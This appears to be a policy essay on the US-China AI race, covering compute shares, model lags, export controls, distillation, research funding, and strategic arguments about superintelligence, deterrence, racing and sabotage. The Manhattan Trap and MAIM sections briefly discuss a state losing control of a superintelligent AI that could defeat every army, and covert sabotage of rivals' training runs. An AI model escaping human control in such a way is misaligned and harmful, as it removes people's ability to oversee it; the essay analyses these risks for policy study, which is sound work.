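Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch AI noted in an earlier study that Germany, Japan and France, which have long had some of the best scientific supercomputers, now play only a marginal role in AI clusters. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

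China's share of compute is uncertain. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because analysts can verify only some of the clusters. Smugglers also brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the compute in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which count towards the host countries' shares.

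Counts of models show a smaller American lead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global (2026), compared with Segal's 40 and 15 for 2024. But a count gives a minor model the same weight as the best in the world, so it is more useful to measure how many months a Chinese model takes to match what an American model could already do.

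| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

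The American government's centre, which tests models for security and other abilities, found DeepSeek V4 weaker in its private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. It concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports. An index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady. The British institute thought the gap was closing, after being six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

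Private tests are harder to prepare for, which is a good reason to trust the American centre's result on DeepSeek. But the centre belongs to a government that is competing with China, and the result depends partly on which subjects it chose to test. DeepSeek V4 almost matched the best American models in mathematics but was further behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

The lag can also change within weeks. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as a turning point. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with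 US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag may now reach nine months, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

The United States has about seven times China's compute, which implies a Chinese lag of about nine months under the rule above. The measured lags are mostly a little shorter. The comparison is crude because a country's total includes chips used for other purposes, such as recommending videos, but it suggests that China does slightly better than expected from its hardware.

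Europe's models trail too. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had passed eight months earlier. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the film-maker and political scientist Charles Ferguson (2026) judged that Russia lags badly at every level, from semiconductors to models. He is a fierce critic of Putin, but Russian companies' use of Chinese models supports his view.

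### Counting papers in other fields

Few other technologies have anything like a capability index, so analysts often count research papers instead. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, does this for 74 technologies in its Critical Technology Tracker. It credits countries for the most cited 10% of papers in each field over five years. ASPI (2024) divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and splits an author's share again if they work for two institutions.

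In its 2026 update, ASPI found that China published more highly cited papers than any other country in 69 of the 74 fields between 2021 and 2025, up from 66 fields in the previous year's update. China took the lead from the United States in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. Japan was in the top five in ten technologies a decade ago and is now in the top five in only three. Britain fell from 48 to 40.

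ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a field. It rates the risk as high when the leading country publishes more than three times as much as the runner-up and has at least eight of the ten best institutions. China now meets this test in 41 fields, up from 33. The new fields include advanced robotics and brain-computer interfaces, two of the five technologies that the Moscow congress had in mind.

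Paper counts measure effort, and ASPI says it does not measure a country's current level in a technology. The two can differ widely. China took the lead in papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, when every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best methods secret, so paper counts omit some of the most important work in the field.

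Strong research also does not guarantee strong manufacturing. E-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* gives the example of advanced aircraft engines. China ranks first in research on them and has a large aerospace industry, but it has struggled to turn the research into engines as good as the best Western ones. These engines depend on alloys and manufacturing experience that engineers develop over decades and seldom publish.

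The tracker is still useful as an early warning. The students who will run laboratories in ten years are training on today's highly cited research, and China rose in the tracker before it rose in AI models. The tracker is a much better guide to what a government has been funding than to which country would win a contest next year.

### What money cannot quickly buy

The worked example assumed that a government could buy as many chips as it could pay for. Most cannot, because the supply chain runs through a handful of companies in a few countries. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading ones (Stanford HAI, 2026). TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and many of the chemicals. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth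 memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it running.

American export controls have stopped China from buying the best lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects that the country will not have its own until after 2030. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, now fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei also lacks memory. Its main chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI thinks this stock will run out during 2026.

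Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year to Nvidia's 5.9 million, but its chips will have only about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, that share could stay around 1% until 2028. More money helps only slowly, because Chinese engineers are trying to repeat decades of other companies' work.

The shortage makes computing power more expensive in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Inner Mongolia site, one of China's largest known AI data centres, cost $6.4 billion and has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. At $79,000 each, the hypothetical $10 billion would buy about 127,000. By the rule above, the price difference would delay a Chinese government programme by about four months.

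An export licence can therefore help a country more than a large budget. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that if the United States let China buy three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia wants the sales, and opponents of export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Projections for Huawei suggest that building one will take at least until the end of the decade.

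Chinese companies have found ways around US export controls on chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI reads the difference as a sign of smuggling. For a long time Chinese companies could also rent chips in other Asian countries, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally legal. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules for data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) has delayed its releases as a result.

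Countries with access to chips still have to wait for power. Berg and Ho note that a plant of more than three gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million over its life, and concludes that speed of connection matters more than the price of electricity or tax breaks. Even SpaceXAI, a very rich company, put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because officials there would approve them sooner.

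Chip factories also take time. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years, and Japan's Rapidus will need about five years to go from its founding to mass production, even if it stays on schedule.

Skilled people are the scarcest resource. A government can pay them more, but educating new ones takes a decade, so in the short run it mostly hires them away from other employers. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered AI researchers enormous pay and recruited some of them personally. This worked reasonably well, since a Meta model was ahead of Kimi K3 by September 2026. But Meta already had computing power equal to more than two million H100 chips for the new staff to use. A country that offered the salaries without the chips would attract fewer people, and Russia has been losing specialists since 2022.

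### How followers catch up cheaply

The second equation makes a lead expensive, but it also helps followers. A follower does not have to rediscover A, because it can often copy others' improved algorithms. Google researchers published the design behind almost all of today's language models in 2017, and DeepSeek later published an account of how it trained R1. In April 2025, two years after GPT-4 came out, Alibaba released a model that comfortably outscored it with less than a quarter of its training compute.

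Governments can avoid the cost of training a model by using an open-weight one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Any country with enough computers to run such a model can therefore be about four months behind by downloading it. A government that spent billions on a national model and ended up a year behind would be worse off than if it had spent nothing on training, though it would have its own trained staff.

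The supply of free Chinese models may not last, however. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

**Distillation** is a third way to save money, and the most controversial. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to respond the same way. The stronger model's developer has already paid to find out which answers and lines of reasoning work, so the imitator needs far less compute to reach a similar level. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

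On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through aggressive and targeted distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

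An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kimi K3's victory in the coding tests favours the second view, because a model that only imitated others would seldom beat them. The result is not conclusive, however, because a developer could combine the strengths of several models by distilling from all of them.

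The gap seems to have widened since September, but nobody can yet tell how much of that came from making distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, which imitators find especially useful. These changes would be expected to widen the gap if distillation had been important. But around the same time, Washington tightened the rules on renting chips and American companies released much better models.

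If the American official is right, some of what America spent on each lead has also helped China catch up, and protecting the models would be a cheaper way to stay ahead than building more data centres. But a company that hides its models' reasoning and limits suspicious customers also makes its product less useful to honest ones.

### Does public money add to private research?

A government programme changes the technological balance only if it adds to what companies would have done anyway. It might instead displace their work, by paying for projects they had already planned or by hiring their staff. Economists call these effects crowding in and crowding out.

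Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested this with defence research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019. They compared industries across rich countries and firms within France. Governments like to fund industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists looked at increases in defence research that came from military needs. American defence research rose after the attacks of September 2001, for example, for reasons unrelated to any particular industry's prospects.

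When government funding for research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending there rose by about 4% to 6%, depending on the version of the paper. Economists call this effect crowding in. In an industry where the state and companies each spend $50 million, an extra $5 million of public money would bring in another $2 million to $3 million from companies. Employment in research rose too, so the money did not just raise salaries.

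Other studies are less encouraging. In a 2000 review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, about a third of the earlier studies reported that public funding displaced private research spending. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much American public research money ends up as higher pay for scientists, because their number hardly changes in the short run. He estimated that studies which ignore this overstate the effect of the spending by 30% to 50%. However, Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of US Energy Department grants to small firms found that an early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital.

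The results probably depend on what is scarce. Goolsbee's argument applies especially to AI chips, since TSMC can make only a limited number each year. If a government buys 300,000 of them, other buyers have to wait. The price of renting chips rose by about 30% early in 2026, mostly because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a large state order would push it up further. A government would be more likely to add something by educating researchers, speeding up grid connections or paying for work that companies neglect. Berg and Ho's national project would instead take much of its compute from the companies themselves.

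Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen also found that when one country's government spent more on research in an industry, companies in that industry in other countries spent more on research too. Some of that increase is probably a response to competition, and some may come from ideas that cross borders. So a country that funds research to gain a lead also gives its rivals a reason, and sometimes the means, to keep up.

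## Would a lead give lasting power?

The best American AI models are about six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A carmaker with that lead could expect a few good quarters before its rivals caught up. Many people who want governments to race for superintelligence think a lead in AI would be worth far more, because the leader could use its AI to extend its lead until nobody could catch up.

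The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. He thought the chance of such a lead depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through the change together.

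Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 for a government AGI project, thought a lead of one to three years would give a decisive military advantage, and that a few months might be enough. He compared this to the advantage the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons and sensors were 20 or 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent researchers to open a technological gap of that size within a few years.

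### What would have to be true

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a lead of months could grow into one of years. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. By the time a rival six months behind reached the same starting point, the leader would be ahead by five years of ordinary progress.

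The argument for a decisive strategic advantage needs six premises:

1. AI can do AI research with little or no human help.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next, for long enough to reach superintelligence.
3. Rivals can't copy or steal the result.
4. The leader can quickly turn research into military power that overcomes even nuclear weapons.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.
6. Rivals don't stop the project before it finishes.

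Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, it takes the same time and progress is steady. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much, it takes a quarter less time than the one before. Algorithms have recently doubled in efficiency about every eight months, so the next doublings would take 8, 6 and 4.5 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within 32 months. If each doubling requires three times as much research, each one takes longer than the last and progress slows. Nobody knows which case applies, and AI researchers would also have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

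AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but the American lead is still a matter of months. If AI is speeding up its own development, that has not yet put one country far ahead. Followers have also kept up by using open-weight models and distillation to copy the leaders. If Chinese spies stole the finished system, as Aschenbrenner himself feared, the United States would lose its lead when it mattered most.

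### Ding: the inventor often isn't the winner

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. He opposes the older "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions.

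| Period | What happened | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain pulled ahead | Trade associations supported a large class of engineers, who spread machinery and factories across many industries |
| Second Industrial Revolution | The United States overtook Britain, while Germany led in chemicals | American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts |
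| Third Industrial Revolution | Japan led in consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States | American firms of all kinds adopted computers, which raised productivity in the 1990s |

Ding thinks training is the main cause. Germany had brilliant chemists, but a country needs many ordinary engineers to use a technology widely. In industrial Britain, these engineers learned at night lectures in mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age they took degrees in computer science. Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that the US government worries too much about inventions leaking out.

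In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accepted the book's diffusion argument but questioned its usefulness. Daniel Drezner objected that it identifies the important technology only in hindsight, and that a government would have to act decades before any change in power became visible. David Kang thought Japan had fallen short for simpler reasons. It had far fewer people than the United States, and its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replied that Japan had been a serious challenger. In the early 1990s, its income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its economy reached 71% of the size of America's, compared with about 65% for China's economy now.

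None of his cases involved a technology that could do research. Steam engines and computers took decades to raise productivity because people had to learn new skills and rebuild their workplaces, which gave other countries time to catch up. If an AI laboratory's AI designs a better AI, the laboratory can gain from using it before any factory adopts it.

Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves a little. Engineers use machine tools to build better machine tools, and chip designers depend on computers. Neither technology produced a leader that nobody could catch, probably because people still did most of the designing. Ding's history is therefore a good guide as long as AI assists researchers, but a much weaker one if AI replaces them.

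Even then, diffusion would matter. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, asked whether AI might spread in a new way, by copying itself and replacing workers. An AI that can do an engineer's job would supply engineering skills itself, so a country short of engineers could adopt it faster than it adopted electricity. That would help countries behind the leader as well as the leader, unless the leader kept the system to itself.

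Armies also have to adopt what laboratories invent. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed national security leaders for *AI and International Security* (2026) and found that many saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

### Does the best technology win wars?

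The Gulf War is a favorable case for the value of a technological lead, because the Iraqi army was badly trained and fought in open desert, where long-range sensors work best. The United States had an even larger technological advantage over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Better weapons made it easier to destroy targets, but they did not create a government in either country that could survive without American troops.

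The nearest historical test of a decisive lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. During that time, the Soviet Union imposed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear attacks to stop the Soviet Union's rise, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but the American government did not launch any. It had only about 50 bombs at the end of 1948, so its lead was arguably too small. A superintelligence might provide far more usable weapons. But a lead gives lasting power only if its holder is willing to use it before rivals catch up.

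Competition over many technologies isn't really a race, because being first brings no permanent advantage. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, two American security analysts, distinguish five AI races between the United States and China, so either country could win some and lose others. A country that uses AI well in its factories might gain more than one whose AI is first to reach a certain test score.

### Can AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

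Since 1945 a weak country with nuclear weapons has been able to deter a strong one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon makes a strong case that AGI will not end this kind of deterrence. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's. Before 1945 a great power could have overrun such a country unless a strong ally protected it. Today North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

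To escape nuclear retaliation, a leader in AI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to work without a full rehearsal. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, all would succeed only about 37% of the time. Backups would improve those odds, but the defender could add decoys and move its weapons at random. A country facing perfect missile defence could deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia, for example, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean.

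The best counter-example concerns submarines, which protect nuclear weapons by being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold, so the following decade brings a century of normal progress. When the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and faster science would not by itself put sensors throughout the oceans. Still, Fearon's defender needs time to build decoys and new launchers, and may not get it if the attacker's research suddenly speeds up.

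Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its missiles may attack first.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model how safety changes when several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

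A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know how able either of them is, µ and e both equal 1, and both teams choose a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level to 0.88, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points. Winning is worth about 0.9, so the team gains about 0.018. It loses 0.01, because the risk of disaster rises by two points in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so it makes the cut, and so does the other team. At a safety level of 0.5, a team would gain 0.01 and lose 0.01 from the same cut, so both stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

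For n teams the stopping point is s = µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Their formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
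| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. The race is safer when ability counts for more, as in the last row, because cutting corners then gains less. Surprisingly, information about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. If the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead can take every precaution. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to work on safety. But his policy works only if the rival stays far behind, and a crash programme gives the rival a strong reason to speed up.

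Nobody can measure µ or e for real countries, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first to finish takes the whole prize, and they leave out inspections and sabotage. Experts also disagree about how information affects the danger of a race. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which each side guesses about the other, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger, because it already leads companies to cut corners. Openness probably helps when it reveals that a rival is holding back, but does harm when it reveals that the rival is about to win.

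### The Manhattan Trap

Many supporters of a race accept these dangers but say that losing would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs behind the race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and care most about survival. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should not race.

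A rational rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently might attack the leader's project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this if the rival hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader could try to hide the project, but its electricity use and chip purchases would reveal it. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. The lead is worth little if the rival can steal the technology, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

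A state that avoided war might still lose control of its AI, which would be especially dangerous if the AI could defeat every army. Such an AI would also probably come from a sudden burst of improvement, which would leave little time to develop safeguards. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

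Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A president who is confident of controlling the AI and surviving any attack will estimate a high payoff, and game theory cannot prove that estimate wrong.

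Their best example shows why promises are not enough. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally terrible, it will build. Inspections could change that decision by bringing the chance that China builds below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, think the military and civilian uses of AI are too closely mixed for traditional arms control. Current practice supports Vaynman and Volpe, since companies build their strongest models for ordinary customers and use the same kinds of chips to train and run them.

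### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rivals would attack, but think the threat could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would expect its rivals to disable any AI project aimed at dominance, so it would not attempt one. They think the United States and China are already in this position.

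They describe how a state could escalate. It would start by spying on its rival's developers. It could then secretly degrade their training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Next it could openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. The target would find it hard to protect itself. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project.

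To keep this from ending in war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder public, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. They think a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to guess how close a project is to success and act before it gets there. There is no agreed sign that a model is about to become dangerous. Mueller adds that victims may not be able to tell who carried out a secret attack, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. A victim that retaliates on a guess may punish the wrong country.

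Sabotage may also achieve little. Attackers can destroy machines more easily than knowledge, and developers can move work to other sites. If doubling computing power is worth roughly three months of progress, a developer that lost half its chips would fall back by about three months. An attack on a large data centre would cut off many ordinary customers and could start a war. A state would take that risk only if it was nearly certain that the project would put it under its rival's control.

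Still, the proposal contains a useful warning for anyone planning a Manhattan Project. A government that announced it was building superintelligence to dominate China would give China a reason to interfere. A company that sells chatbots would provoke China much less, even if it used similar technology.

### What Trump and Xi seem to believe

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen on 19 November, without defining it, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

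The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side would start a major military operation without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither government has explained how the military promise would work.

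The promise covers the use of AI in war, so both countries can still build any model they like. Katzke and Futerman would class it as a weak commitment, because a leader who broke it would lose only some credibility. But it shows that both leaders see a shared danger in AI, which is necessary before they can trust each other on anything larger.

Chip sales are better evidence of what the two governments believe. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Yet Washington still licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own chip industry.

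Neither policy makes sense for a government convinced that a few months' lead will decide who rules the world. If Washington believed that, it would sell China no advanced chips, and if Beijing did, it would buy every H200 it could get. Both governments seem instead to treat AI as a very important long-term rivalry, though the evidence is not conclusive, because Bessent has a political interest in describing the limits as firm and Chinese firms have other ways to obtain computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to stay ahead even without expecting a final victory. Putin goes further and now says that even the latest AI does not guarantee superiority.

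### What can a middle power do?

Russia, Japan and the European states can't match American or Chinese spending on frontier models. They have four main options, and the value of each depends on whether AI spreads gradually or gives one country a decisive strategic advantage.

| Option | If AI spreads gradually | If one country gains a decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in one field | Brings income and bargaining power | Useful until the leader can do without it |
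| Adopt AI widely | Probably the largest gain | Little protection |
| Join an ally | Access to better models and computers | Depends on the ally's goodwill |
| Press for limits | May slow some useful work | The only option that makes this outcome less likely |

**Leading in one field** gives a country the most power when others can't do without the product. The Netherlands has this position through ASML, and Japan has some of it in chip materials. In Ding's account, leading in chemistry did not make Germany the strongest economy, but such a lead can still give a smaller country some influence. It takes decades to build, so a government that lacks one can't buy it in time for the next generation of models.

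**Adoption** is the cheapest option and follows directly from Ding's work. A country can start from open-weight models and spend its money on training engineers, nurses and managers to use them. This would help even if nobody built superintelligence. Japan has made adoption an explicit goal, and Europe has many factories where it could begin.

An alliance suits Japan better than it suits Russia. Japan has no nuclear weapons and already depends on the United States for its defence, so relying on American computers would make it only somewhat more vulnerable, less so than a country that defends itself. Russia's obvious partner is China, whose models Russian companies already use, but Russia would be the junior partner and would have few ways to object if Chinese policy changed. European countries have the hardest choice because they rely on American protection but quarrel with Washington over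 technology rules.

If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI will make Russia poorer and its conventional army weaker, but its nuclear weapons will still prevent anyone from conquering it. Making its submarines and launchers harder to find may therefore be its cheapest protection against a superintelligent rival. France and Britain have the same protection on a smaller scale, but Japan, Germany and most other middle powers have no nuclear weapons of their own.

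**Pressing for limits** requires little of a middle power and could matter a great deal. In the race model, raising the number of equal teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when nobody knows any team's ability. A middle power that joined the race for superintelligence would therefore add to a danger it shares, though much less if it were far behind the leaders. It could do more good by helping to check that others kept their promises. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. Countries that make chip equipment and materials would be useful members because they could refuse to supply anyone who broke the rules.

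Middle powers can't create such a system alone. The United States and China would have to accept inspections of their most valuable companies, and nothing they have announced so far would require either to open a data centre to inspectors.
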